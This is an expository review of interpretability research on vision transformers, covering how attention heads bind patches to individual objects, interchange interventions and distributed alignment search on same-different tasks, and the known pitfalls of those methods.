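Sabri and colleagues used matched pairs to compare the parts of a head in eight frozen base-size networks. They scored each pair of patches by the similarity of the patches' queries, keys or values, by the query-key score between them, and by the attention between them. For comparison, they measured how similar the whole tokens were. They chose the best layer and head for each measure using 102 development images from the Pascal VOC collection, then applied those choices unchanged to other photographs.

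The table gives the AUC on 1,414 COCO images. The last column uses whichever of the four measures based on queries, keys or attention did best on the development images.

| Network | Whole tokens | Values | Queries, keys or attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.565 | 0.589 | 0.730 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
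| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.702 |
| Supervised ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. The last column has the highest number in every row, though only by a small margin in the supervised network. At the same heads, values better indicated which category a patch belonged to. A head can therefore direct the patches of two zebras to different places while collecting information from both that identifies them as zebras.

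Whole tokens may still contain information about individuals despite their low scores, since heads compute their queries and keys from them. Cosine similarity, the measure used for whole tokens, combines all 768 numbers into one score, so larger signals about category and appearance can hide a small signal about individuals. A trained probe might well recover that small signal.

### Attention addresses

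Two patches on the same zebra may barely attend to each other but still attend to the same other part of the image. Sabri and colleagues found that comparing two patches' full attention patterns separated individuals better than measuring how much the patches attended to each other, in 14 of 16 combinations of network and image set.

They summarise each patch's attention by its average destination, which they call the attention address. If $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the attention weights rescaled to sum to 1 over the image patches, the address of patch $i$ is

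$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j .$$

A patch that gives half its attention to row 4, column 3 and half to row 6, column 5 has the address (5, 4), so the address may fall on a patch that receives no attention.

Most of the detailed tests concern head 2 in layer 10 of a 12-layer DINOv2. On held-out VOC images, its addresses reached an AUC of 0.870. Nearby patches might share an address just because each attends to its surroundings, so Sabri and colleagues built artificial attention maps that depended only on distance. These scored 0.518, and real attention maps borrowed from a different photograph scored 0.523. The addresses therefore depend on the objects in the current image.

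The next test used 215 COCO scenes with several people. Each same-person pair consisted of two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, and each different-person pair consisted of the same two parts from two different people. Whole-token similarity scored 0.651 and value similarity 0.720, while the address, with only two numbers per patch, scored 0.935. Parts of one person therefore tend to share an address even when they look different.

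Identical objects get different addresses. Sabri and colleagues pasted two pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto a background, using three zebras and three backgrounds. In all nine combinations, the copies had separate addresses in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 shifted by 4.68 patches on average, while the other copy's shifted by 0.98.

### How a query selects a region

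To explain how patches that look different come to attend to one region, Sabri and colleagues looked for information about position in the keys. They averaged the DINOv2 head's keys at each grid position over the 102 development images, which cancels much of what is specific to any one picture. They then fitted the average key as a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$, both centred and scaled:

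$$\bar{k}(r,c) \approx u_0 + u_1 r + u_2 c + u_3 r^2 + u_4 c^2 + u_5 rc.$$

Each $u$ is a vector of 64 numbers. This function accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the average key across positions, compared with 67 per cent for a fit without the squared and product terms.

Attention depends on the dot product of a query with each key. If the keys contained only this positional pattern, the score that query $q_i$ gives to a position would be

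$$F_i(r,c) = \theta_{i1} r + \theta_{i2} c + \theta_{i3} r^2 + \theta_{i4} c^2 + \theta_{i5} rc ,$$

where $\theta_{i1} = q_i^\top u_1$, $\theta_{i2} = q_i^\top u_2$, and so on. The term with $u_0$ disappears because it is the same everywhere, and the softmax ignores constants. Sabri and colleagues call the five coefficients the patch's spatial request, and write them as $\theta_i = Bq_i$, where the rows of $B$ are the five remaining $u$ vectors.

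The squared terms allow the score to peak inside the image, whereas a linear score always rises towards an edge. With $\theta_{i1} = 2$ and $\theta_{i3} = -1$ and the other coefficients at zero, the score is $2r - r^2$, which is highest at $r = 1$. On a grid of 14 rows, that is about four rows from the centre. Varying the five coefficients can direct a query's attention to a broad or narrow region almost anywhere.

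Applying the softmax to $F_i$ gives a predicted attention map, and its average position is the requested destination. Across all patches in the 215 scenes, this prediction explained 62 per cent of the variation in the real addresses, without fitting one to the other. The remaining variation comes from image-specific information in the keys and errors in the fit. The requests separated individual objects with an AUC of 0.872 on held-out VOC images, compared with 0.517 for the same procedure in an untrained network.

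Sabri and colleagues also grouped patches with similar requests to see whether this would recover whole objects. They scored the groups with a version of the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groupings and 1 for perfect ones, counting only patches on objects. On 1,587 COCO images with repeated objects, grouping by requests scored 0.615, while grouping by DINOv2's final features scored 0.289. Grouping by position alone scored 0.325, so the requests contain more than the patch's location. Many of the groups spill into the background, so they don't outline objects cleanly.

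### Swapping a spatial request

A request might predict attention without controlling it. In each of the 215 scenes, Sabri and colleagues therefore chose a patch on person A and another on person B, and gave A's patch the request of B's. They made the smallest change to the query that would do this,

$$\Delta q = B^{+}(\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. The change was large, with an average length of 0.60 times that of the query itself. As a control, they made random changes of the same length that left the request as it was, which means that $B\Delta q = 0$.

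The measure was the attention that the patch gave to person B minus the attention it gave to person A, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$. Before the edit, the average was $-0.50$. Swapping the request raised it to $+0.22$, while the control edits left it at $-0.49$. Applying half of the change brought it to $-0.21$ and three quarters brought it to $+0.03$, so attention moved gradually from person A to person B.

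The average destination of attention moved by 3.68 patches, close to the predicted 3.81. Control edits of the same size in other directions moved it by only 0.40. The predicted shift explained 82 per cent of the variation in the actual shift. Five directions out of 64, fitted without any object labels, were therefore enough to predict where attention would move. This is more informative than the fact that attention changed, which is expected when a query is edited because attention is calculated from queries.

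The swap also reversed the balance of attention in the selected heads of six of the other seven networks and in the larger DINOv2. In SigLIP the reversal appeared only after the two most-attended patches were left out, because the head sends about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch, an attention sink. The exception was the supervised network, where the selected head still attended more to person A. The selection rule chose that head in only 8 per cent of random divisions of the development images. In the head it chose most often, the swap did reverse the balance.

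The edit had little effect on later heads. The balance of attention between B and A changed from $-0.36$ to $-0.25$ in one head in layer 11 of DINOv2, and from $-0.28$ to $-0.24$ in one in layer 12, so both still gave more attention to person A. The edit redirects one head but doesn't reassign the patch to another person in the rest of the network.

This is a limited test of whether the network carries an identity forward, because the edit changed only one patch's query in one head. Later heads could still get the correct identity from the layer's other eleven heads or from person A's other patches, all of which were unedited. Editing every patch of person A, in all the heads that separate individuals, would better test whether later layers depend on this signal.

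Editing one head can sometimes change a vision transformer's output. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) showed BEiT, which fills in missing parts of images, a dart shape with its notch hidden. BEiT normally fills the notch and completes a triangle. When they reduced the output of one first-layer head to 0.3 of its usual size, BEiT's predictions shifted towards leaving the notch open. They selected this result after trying several candidate heads and a wide range of scales.

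### Why the studies disagree about MAE

Li and colleagues found almost no binding in MAE, yet MAE is among the best networks in both of the later studies.

| | Li and colleagues | Tartaglini and Lepori | Sabri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ADE20K photographs | Synthetic blobs and curves | VOC and COCO photographs |
| Different-object pairs | Mostly different categories or background | Identical twins | Same category, matched offsets |
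| Size of MAE | Large | Base | Base |
| How they read binding | Trained quadratic probe | Trained quadratic probe | Similarity of queries, keys, values and tokens, and attention |
| Result for MAE | 76.3%, baseline 72.6% | 99.0%, baseline 50.1% | AUC 0.765, joint highest on COCO |

The type of readout can't fully explain the disagreement, because the first two studies used the same kind of probe and got opposite results. Model size might contribute, and nobody has run all three tests on one MAE. But in DINOv2, accuracy on Li and colleagues' test varied by less than four points from the smallest model to the largest, so size alone seems unlikely to explain why MAE is among the best networks on one test and the worst on another.

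The choice of pairs is a more likely cause. In a reconstruction of Li and colleagues' test, *Objects as Addresses* found that only 1.0 per cent of pairs came from two different objects of the same category, so the test mainly measures information about category. MAE may encode little about category and still distinguish individual objects well. Consistent with this, grouping MAE's patches by their final features scored only 0.177, while grouping them by one head's queries scored 0.617, slightly higher than in DINOv2.

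Li and colleagues' image preparation may also have hurt MAE's results. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole. To give the other networks a matching grid of patches, the researchers enlarged the photographs to the same size and cut them into smaller crops, at least for CLIP, the example they describe. Patches in different crops could not exchange information through attention, and their position vectors would give their positions within the crop, not the whole photograph. Every network had the same baseline of 72.6 per cent, which suggests the test included pairs from different crops. A network could still match such patches by category, which would favour CLIP and the supervised network over MAE.

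MAE's low score on photographs is therefore poor evidence that it cannot bind. If it does bind well, it would already have the information needed to assemble objects, so something else would have to explain why it lacks separate stages after same-different training.

### Whether binding fades in late layers

Li and colleagues also reported that DINOv2-Large separates identical cars in its middle layers and increasingly merges them in later layers. In *Objects as Addresses*, however, the zebra copies are still separate in layer 10 of 12. The difference in network size probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Sabri and colleagues found a head in layer 22 of 24 in DINOv2-Large whose requests separated the body parts of different people with an AUC of 0.955. At about the same depth, Li and colleagues found a sharp drop in how well a linear probe could read a patch's position.

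Both findings can hold if they concern different parts of the token. As tokens encode more about category, the tokens for two identical cars will become more similar, whether a probe compares whole tokens or only directions that also reflect category. A few other directions may still carry enough positional information for one head to distinguish the cars. *Objects as Addresses* reports low scores for whole-token similarity and high scores for single heads, which fits this account.

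The twin-blob experiment offers some support for fading. Tartaglini and Lepori trained their probes to separate identical objects, so the probes' unfamiliarity with exact copies can't explain the results. Accuracy still peaked around layers 1 and 2 in the supervised ImageNet networks, and around layer 4 in CLIP with 16-pixel patches. In these networks, at least, binding is easiest to read from the tokens well before the final layer.

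The evidence that binding fades is weaker for DINOv2. Researchers could test this by training a quadratic probe on offset-matched pairs at every layer and comparing it with the best head in each layer. A network that judges sameness may not need binding to last to the final layer. CLIP's attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6 on discrimination, so information that keeps the objects separate would matter most up to about that layer.

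### The heads that compare objects

The continuity heads and the heads with separate addresses help show which patches belong together, in networks not fine-tuned on discrimination or RMTS. Neither type has any known role in deciding whether two objects match. Lepori and colleagues studied networks trained on those tasks, but they intervened on the residual stream and left the study of particular heads and MLPs to future work. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have ablated heads in a vision transformer trained to judge whether two objects are the same.

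The closest experiments are on vision-language models. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied models that must match a shape in one image to one of four in another. These models encode each image separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model. Zhang found 16 to 32 heads through which tokens of the second image attend to the first. Redistributing this attention without changing its total lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on matching exact shapes or the same physical point. Doing the same to random heads, or to heads with similar amounts of attention, lowered it by at most 7 points. Minegishi and colleagues used activation patching to find heads that push a model towards matching relations or matching objects. Both studies show that it is feasible to test the role of heads in visual comparison, but neither examined heads inside the image network.

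Zhang's method would suit the CLIP network of Lepori and colleagues. The obvious heads to edit are those in layer 6 that attend from one object to the other. A researcher could redirect only that attention, keep its total constant, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from making the same edit to other heads in layer 6. The researcher would need to report accuracy separately for matching pairs, pairs that differ only in colour and pairs that differ only in shape, because a network that could no longer compare objects might answer "different" every time and still get every mismatched pair right.

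Even a large effect from removing or editing a head would show only how information about one object reaches the other. The MLP that follows could make the comparison, so a full account of the circuit would require ablating MLPs as well as heads.

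## Swapping an object's shape or colour inside the network

Lepori and colleagues intervened on object tokens instead of attention heads, overwriting part of an object's tokens. If the network has separate codes for colour and shape, this should make it treat, say, an orange cross as a brown one. They then checked whether its same-or-different answer changed as it should if the object in the picture had changed colour.

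### Interchange interventions

The method, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching. A researcher copies some of the activations at a chosen layer from a run on a source image into a run on a base image.

To interpret the result, the researcher needs a prediction of how the answer should change. The prediction comes from a causal model, a short program whose variables the network might represent. For discrimination, Lepori and colleagues used this program:

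1. Extract the shape and colour of each object.
2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colours.
3. Answer "same" if both comparisons find a match, and "different" otherwise.

If the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, the program outputs "different". Changing the orange cross's colour to brown in the program changes its output to "same". If copying some part of a brown object's tokens into the orange cross's tokens also changes the network's output to "same", that part behaves like the program's colour variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's output matches the program's.

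A high score supports the first step of the program more than the other two, because a program that counted mismatched properties and answered "same" when the count was zero would predict the same result as this one for every colour swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) for the more general finding that many algorithms can fit the same network.

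### Distributed alignment search

A token has 768 numbers, and colour need not occupy a fixed few of them. It could be spread over all of them as a pattern. Earlier methods assigned each variable its own group of neurons and searched for the right group by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove both limitations. DAS learns a rotation of the activations, so that a variable spread over many neurons can line up with a few of the new coordinates. It then swaps those coordinates:

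1. Multiply the base token $h_b$ and the source token $h_s$ by a rotation matrix $R$.
2. Replace the coordinates selected by a mask $m$ with those of the source.
3. Rotate back, and put the result in place of the base token.

In one formula, with $\odot$ for multiplying coordinate by coordinate,

$$\hat h = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big].$$

In two dimensions, let the base token be (3, 1) and the source token (1, 5), and suppose the learned axes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The coordinates on these axes are the sum and the difference of the two numbers, each divided by $\sqrt 2$:

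| | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 1) | $4/\sqrt2$ | $2/\sqrt2$ |
| Source (1, 5) | $6/\sqrt2$ | $-4/\sqrt2$ |
| After swapping the first coordinate | $6/\sqrt2$ | $2/\sqrt2$ |

Rotating back gives (4, 2), which has the source's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 2. If the sum encoded colour and the difference encoded shape, the base token would now have the source's colour but keep its own shape. Swapping the first raw number instead would give (1, 1), whose sum and difference match neither token's.

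DAS finds the axes by training. It runs many swaps, compares the network's answers with the program's, and adjusts $R$ to reduce the error, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The original version needed a researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made that choice part of the training, and Lepori and colleagues used a related version that learns a mask over individual coordinates. If $c$ is the program's answer, the quantity to minimise is roughly

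$$-\log p(c \mid \hat h) + 0.001 \times (\text{number of coordinates swapped}).$$

The mask's values start between 0 and 1, which blends base and source, and gradually move to 0 or 1, so that each coordinate is either swapped or left alone. Lepori and colleagues trained a separate rotation and mask for each property at each layer, with 20 passes through the data, and tested them on pairs made from the network's test images.

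### Choosing the source images

If the source image's answer were "same", a swap could produce that answer by copying the answer itself instead of a colour. Lepori and colleagues therefore used two images with the same correct answer in each discrimination test, and the swap had to produce the opposite answer to succeed.

To turn "different" into "same", they started with two objects that differed only in colour, such as the orange and brown crosses. The source image also showed two different objects, one of them brown. To turn "same" into "different", they used a source image with two matching objects of another colour. In both cases the source image had the same answer as the original, so merely copying that answer would fail every test. They built the tests for shape in the same way.

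A successful colour swap must also leave shape unchanged. If it disturbed the first cross's shape, the network should still output "different" even after the colours matched. This is why Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as disentangled.

How strict this requirement is depends on the source object. If it is a brown star, copying only its colour produces two brown crosses, while copying the whole object produces a brown star and a brown cross, which are still "different". If it is a brown cross, copying the whole object works just as well as copying its colour. Lepori and colleagues do not state how often the source object in discrimination tests has the same shape as the object being changed. Copying the whole object always works in tests that go from "same" to "different", because one changed property is enough. If half the tests went in each direction, whole-object copying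 would score 50 per cent when the shapes never matched and 100 per cent when they always did.

The penalty on swapped coordinates pushes DAS towards copying less than the whole object, but doesn't guarantee this. Lepori and colleagues report no whole-object swap for comparison. Running one would take little compute, since it requires no training, and would show how much of the score depends on separating shape from colour.

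### Shuffling the four patches

In networks with 16-pixel patches, Lepori and colleagues used the same rotation and mask for all four of an object's tokens. During training, they shuffled the source object's tokens at random, so the base object's top-right token might receive information from the source object's bottom-left token.

Training with shuffled tokens sets a mild condition for colour, because one patch is usually enough to show it, but a much harder one for shape, because exchanging fragments of the outline would scramble it. Training therefore favours directions that encode the whole object's shape in every one of its tokens. If DAS finds such directions by layer 3, for example, the early attention within objects has probably done more than pass around local edges.

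However, Lepori and colleagues did not shuffle the tokens when they tested the swaps, so each base token received information from the source token in the same position. Directions that held only a fragment of the outline could therefore score better in the test than in training. Testing with shuffled tokens would give more direct evidence of whether every token encodes the whole shape.

### Results by layer

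In CLIP, Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces (the sets of directions that the mask selects) for colour and shape in the early layers, on both the discrimination and RMTS tasks. From layer 5 onward, swapping these properties in the object tokens worked no better than chance, and sometimes worse. DINOv2 gave similar results, which they describe as highly disentangled. Colour and shape were less separate in the supervised ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks, and in the network trained from scratch.

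Chance is a slightly misleading baseline for these scores because every test requires the answer to change. A swap with no effect would score close to zero if the network judged the base images correctly. A swap that makes the network always answer "same", or always answer "different", could score 50 per cent. A score well below 50 per cent suggests that the network mostly keeps its original answer.

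The failure in later layers fits the idea that the network has already used the object's colour and shape by then. Once other tokens contain the old colour, or the result of comparing it, changing the colour in the object's own tokens would no longer affect the answer. Huang and Chang found something similar in their counting network, where replacing object tokens in the final layers did not change the answer.

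The timing is slightly odd for discrimination, though. Attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6, so a swap at layer 5 might still be expected to affect the comparison. Perhaps the network has done most of the comparison before the peak, since this attention grows throughout the early layers. Alternatively, the object tokens may still matter at layer 5 but encode colour and shape in a form that a rotation cannot separate. Swapping all of an object's tokens whole at layer 5 would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answer changed, the tokens would still matter and DAS would have missed something in them.

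### The wrong-object control

By layer 3, some information about an object's colour might have spread beyond that object's tokens to every object in the image. To check, Lepori and colleagues applied the trained swaps but took the information from the wrong object in the source image. For example, if the right source object is a brown cross and its neighbour is a green cross, copying the neighbour's colour into an orange cross should not make the orange cross match a brown one.

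The control can succeed by accident when the correct answer changes from "same" to "different", because almost any new colour will make two matching objects differ. It should fail when the correct answer changes from "different" to "same". Its accuracy never rose above chance, which supports the claim that each object's tokens hold that object's own properties.

The control also counts against the possibility that the swaps changed the network's answer only by disrupting it. Every test requires a changed answer, so a disruption that always reversed the decision would get a perfect score. But it would probably reverse the decision with the wrong object too, and the control scores suggest that this did not happen.

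### Why RMTS scores may stay near 50 per cent

The source images for RMTS have a weakness that the discrimination images don't have. To change the colour or shape of an object in one pair, Lepori and colleagues took the new property from an object in the other pair. They made the source image by copying the base image and editing that second object's colour or shape.

If the second object belongs to a matching pair, editing it breaks the match and reverses the correct answer for the source image. The swap is also meant to reverse the answer for the base image, by changing the network's judgement of the first pair. The two reversed answers are the same, so copying the source image's final answer would pass the test without transferring any colour or shape. If the second object's pair was already "different", editing the object leaves the source image's answer unchanged, and copying that answer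 fails the test.

| Verdicts on the two pairs | Share of images | How often copying the answer works | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "same" | 25% | Always | 25 points |
| One "same", one "different" | 50% | Half the time | 25 points |
| Both "different" | 25% | Never | 0 points |

Copying the final answer would therefore score about 50 per cent. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RMTS scores stay near 50 per cent in deeper layers. They could check by scoring tests with a matching source pair separately from the others. A swap that copied the answer would pass nearly all of the first kind and fail nearly all of the second, while a swap that flipped answers at random would score about the same on both.

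The shortcut cannot explain scores well above 50 per cent in the early layers. But a score of 50 per cent in a late layer is poor evidence that the object tokens no longer affect the answer, because they might contain the answer itself.

### Whether DAS can create the effect it finds

DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted answer, so it may find directions that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a very small network. From an input $x$, the network computes three hidden values and an output:

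$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The output depends on the input only through $h_3$. The network never uses $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, although the output would respond if it changed. Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two values. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ must rise from 1 to 5, and the swap shares the increase equally between them:

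$$(1, 0, 1) \to (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5 .$$

The swap produces exactly the output that the source input would give, but only by taking information from a value that the network ignores and passing it through a value that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of apparent success an illusion. One of their checks is to remove the ignored part of the direction and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only $h_2$, which is zero for both inputs, so the swap no longer has an effect.

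Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses those directions isn't necessarily unfaithful. Atticus Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-wrote both the objection and the reply.

Lepori and colleagues acknowledged the dispute and applied DAS only to the residual stream, following what they describe as best practice. Makelov and colleagues had argued that swaps there are less prone to illusions than swaps inside an MLP. Their experiments on a language model choosing between two names support this. In an MLP, swapping an illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the original name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole MLP output increased it by 8 per cent. In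 the residual stream, swapping the learned direction and swapping the whole vector had effects of similar size.

### Effects larger than those of a whole swap

The learned direction in the residual stream still had a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this kind of excess is common and comes mostly from the training objective.

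Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. For small changes, swapping everything moves the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, while swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves it by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

In their example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so a whole swap has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.207. Swapping only along the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of about −0.207, and a whole swap includes both. DAS can therefore have a larger effect than a whole swap by leaving out the negative part, without isolating any variable more cleanly.

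Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with the whole swap at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six small language models. DAS moved the output significantly further at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but the whole swap had no significant one, even when they combined it with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap, instead of rewarding it for producing the predicted answer, most of the excess effect disappeared.

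Lepori and colleagues used an objective that rewards larger effects. Their accuracy scores measure only whether a swap changes the answer, so they would not show how much further than necessary it moves the output. DAS could therefore succeed at some layers where the network itself makes little use of the object tokens.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a whole swap, which replaces all of an object's tokens, beside every learned one. For colour, the fair comparison uses a source object that differs only in colour. A whole swap should then have the same effect as swapping the colour alone, so a much larger effect from DAS would be a warning sign. If the source object differs in both colour and shape, a whole swap should fail to turn "different" into "same", so DAS has to do better. A test with both kinds of source object would check for inflated effects and for separate properties at once.

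### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They trained an intervention to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "man" required "is" and "woman" required "are". Neither English nor the model follows such a rule. The intervention still worked, through what they call a parasite feature, by linking a direction that distinguishes the two genders to another that controls the verb.

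Their strongest examples used a rotation followed by a small linear transformation of two coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than the rotation DAS uses. Rotations alone had weaker effects on the verb, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, under stricter conditions. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore reduces the risk of parasite features but does not eliminate it.

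A swap that worked only through a fixed link between a colour change and one answer would fail the discrimination tests. When an orange cross is changed to brown, the answer should become "same" if the other cross is brown and "different" if it is orange, so a fixed link would give the wrong answer in one of these cases. To get both right, later layers must somehow compare the new colour with the other object's colour. This makes the results of Lepori and colleagues more convincing than those of a swap that always pushes the answer in one direction, though the comparison could still run through a pathway that the network seldom uses.

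Removing the subspace, known as ablation, would test whether the network needs it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran this kind of test on a feature that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Removing the feature's two directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model could evidently add without them.

If the same test were run on a same-different network, removing the colour subspace from both objects should make the network classify an orange cross and a brown cross as the same, but leave its output for two brown objects of different shapes mostly unchanged. Removing the shape subspace should do the reverse. Lepori and colleagues did not report such a test. A null result would be inconclusive because other components might compensate for the loss, but the predicted pattern would be hard to explain if the network did not normally use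 these subspaces.

### Linear and nonlinear maps

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. A more flexible map could find variables stored in curved or tangled forms, but it would also find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

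Their experiments used a task with the same structure as RMTS. The network received four short vectors and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

With rotations, the two separate verdicts were easy to find in the first layers of a small trained network, but accuracy fell sharply in the third. A nonlinear map was nearly perfect in every layer. However, the best nonlinear maps also scored above 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights, while simpler maps reached high scores only as the network learned.

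The theorem depends on unrestricted maps, so it does not make the early successes in CLIP, which used rotations, meaningless. The failures from layer 5 onward show only that DAS found no suitable directions there. A nonlinear map might still find colour and shape in the same tokens, but that success would be hard to interpret because the map might have done the computation itself.

Testing on new material offers some protection. In another experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, a nonlinear map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. Lepori and colleagues tested DAS on new images, but these contained the same 16 shapes and 16 colours as the training images. Training the colour swap on twelve colours and testing it on the other four would be a harder test. Their later experiments, which put invented vectors into the subspaces, come closer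 to this.

### Activations outside the normal range

Swapping can also combine values that never occur together. Suppose a network's activations always lie inside a circle of radius 1, and a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated swaps will eventually produce a point outside almost any such region, except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. The paper's experiments also found this effect with DAS and two other common methods.

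An edit that pushes a vector outside its normal range is harmless if later layers don't use the unusual part of the vector, but in other cases it can give misleading results. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which an edit produced the expected answer only by switching on a unit that stayed off for every natural input of that class. The network did not normally reach the answer this way.

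The images used by Lepori and colleagues should limit this problem. They include every combination of the 16 shapes and 16 colours, so changing an orange cross to brown produces an object that exists in the dataset. If colour and shape vary independently in the tokens, a swap should stay within the range of values that real images produce. This helps less for the networks trained on only 32 objects, because a swap can create a combination that was absent from their training images. Even with the full dataset, a swap at layer 3 changes only one object's tokens, and other tokens may still hold traces of the old colour.

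Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls each swapped vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. In a synthetic task, training on this term alone reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

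In a same-different network, it is easy to get the vectors that an unedited picture produces. After changing an orange cross to brown inside the network, a researcher could run the network on a picture of a brown cross in the same place and compare the two sets of tokens. If the tokens were close, and later attention followed the same pattern in both runs, it would be much harder to argue that the swap had activated a pathway that an unedited picture would not.

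## Whether the network represents sameness itself

If changing an object's colour inside the network changes its answer from "different" to "same", later layers have presumably compared the new colour with the other object's. They might use a general comparison that works for any two colours, or they might have learned separately what a match looks like for each training colour. To test how general the comparison is, Lepori and colleagues put invented colours and shapes into the tokens. They also looked for a single code for "same" and "different" that works for every pair of objects.

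### The dispute over abstract relations

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands one combination of concepts can also understand others built from the same parts. They doubted that networks of simple units could explain this. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard sequences with the pattern ABA recognised the pattern in new sounds, but the networks the researchers tested did not carry it over to new items. In 2001, Marcus argued that standard feed-forward networks could not learn even identity as a general rule. Other researchers published networks that seemed to succeed, but the two sides never agreed on how much generalisation a network had to show.

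Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, adopted a strict standard, under which no item in the test may appear in training. They also explained why earlier networks had failed. Those networks often had a separate input unit for each item or property. Training changes the weight from input unit $j$ to hidden unit $k$ by an amount proportional to the input's activity $x_j$:

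$$\Delta w_{jk} \propto x_j\,\delta_k ,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error signal at the hidden unit. If an item never appears in training, its unit stays at zero and its weights never change. When the item finally appears in a test, the network's response depends on random starting weights.

The problem disappears if each item is a vector with non-zero numbers in every position, because every weight then gets trained. With random vectors of ten numbers, a network with one hidden layer needed upwards of 1,000 examples to become almost perfect at judging whether two new vectors were identical. Geiger and colleagues also wrote down weights that solve the task exactly. The hidden units compute the differences between the two vectors in both directions and set negative values to zero, and the output adds them up:

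$$\sum_k \big[\max(0, a_k - b_k) + \max(0, b_k - a_k)\big] = \sum_k |a_k - b_k| .$$

For $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 5)$, the absolute differences sum to $2 + 4 = 6$. This sum is zero only when the vectors are identical, so the comparison works for any numbers.

A network may not need many examples of different items to learn one. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* estimates the accuracy on new items of a small network that reshapes its features strongly during training. With $L$ training items and $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, it is about

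$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2 - L)}{13(\pi - 2)}}\right).$$

Five items give about 97 per cent, and sixteen give practically 100. A network whose features hardly change may need far more items, up to a number that grows with the square of the vectors' length. Lepori and colleagues used sixteen colours and sixteen shapes. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained network in small steps, so it is not obvious which case is closer to their networks.

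### Inventing colours and shapes

For the first test, Lepori and colleagues used the colour and shape subspaces found with DAS. To turn "different" into "same", they took an image whose objects differed only in colour and overwrote the colour part of both objects with one invented vector. To turn "same" into "different", they gave each object a different invented vector. They repeated this for shape, and made the vectors in four ways.

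| Vector | How it is made | Success in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Sum of the vectors from two real objects | Highest |
| Averaged | Half of such a sum | Partial |
| Sampled | Each coordinate drawn separately from a bell curve fitted to its real values | Limited |
| Random | Each coordinate drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 | None |

All the methods worked best at layers 2 and 3. Failures in later layers reveal little, because even swaps between real objects stop working from layer 5 onward.

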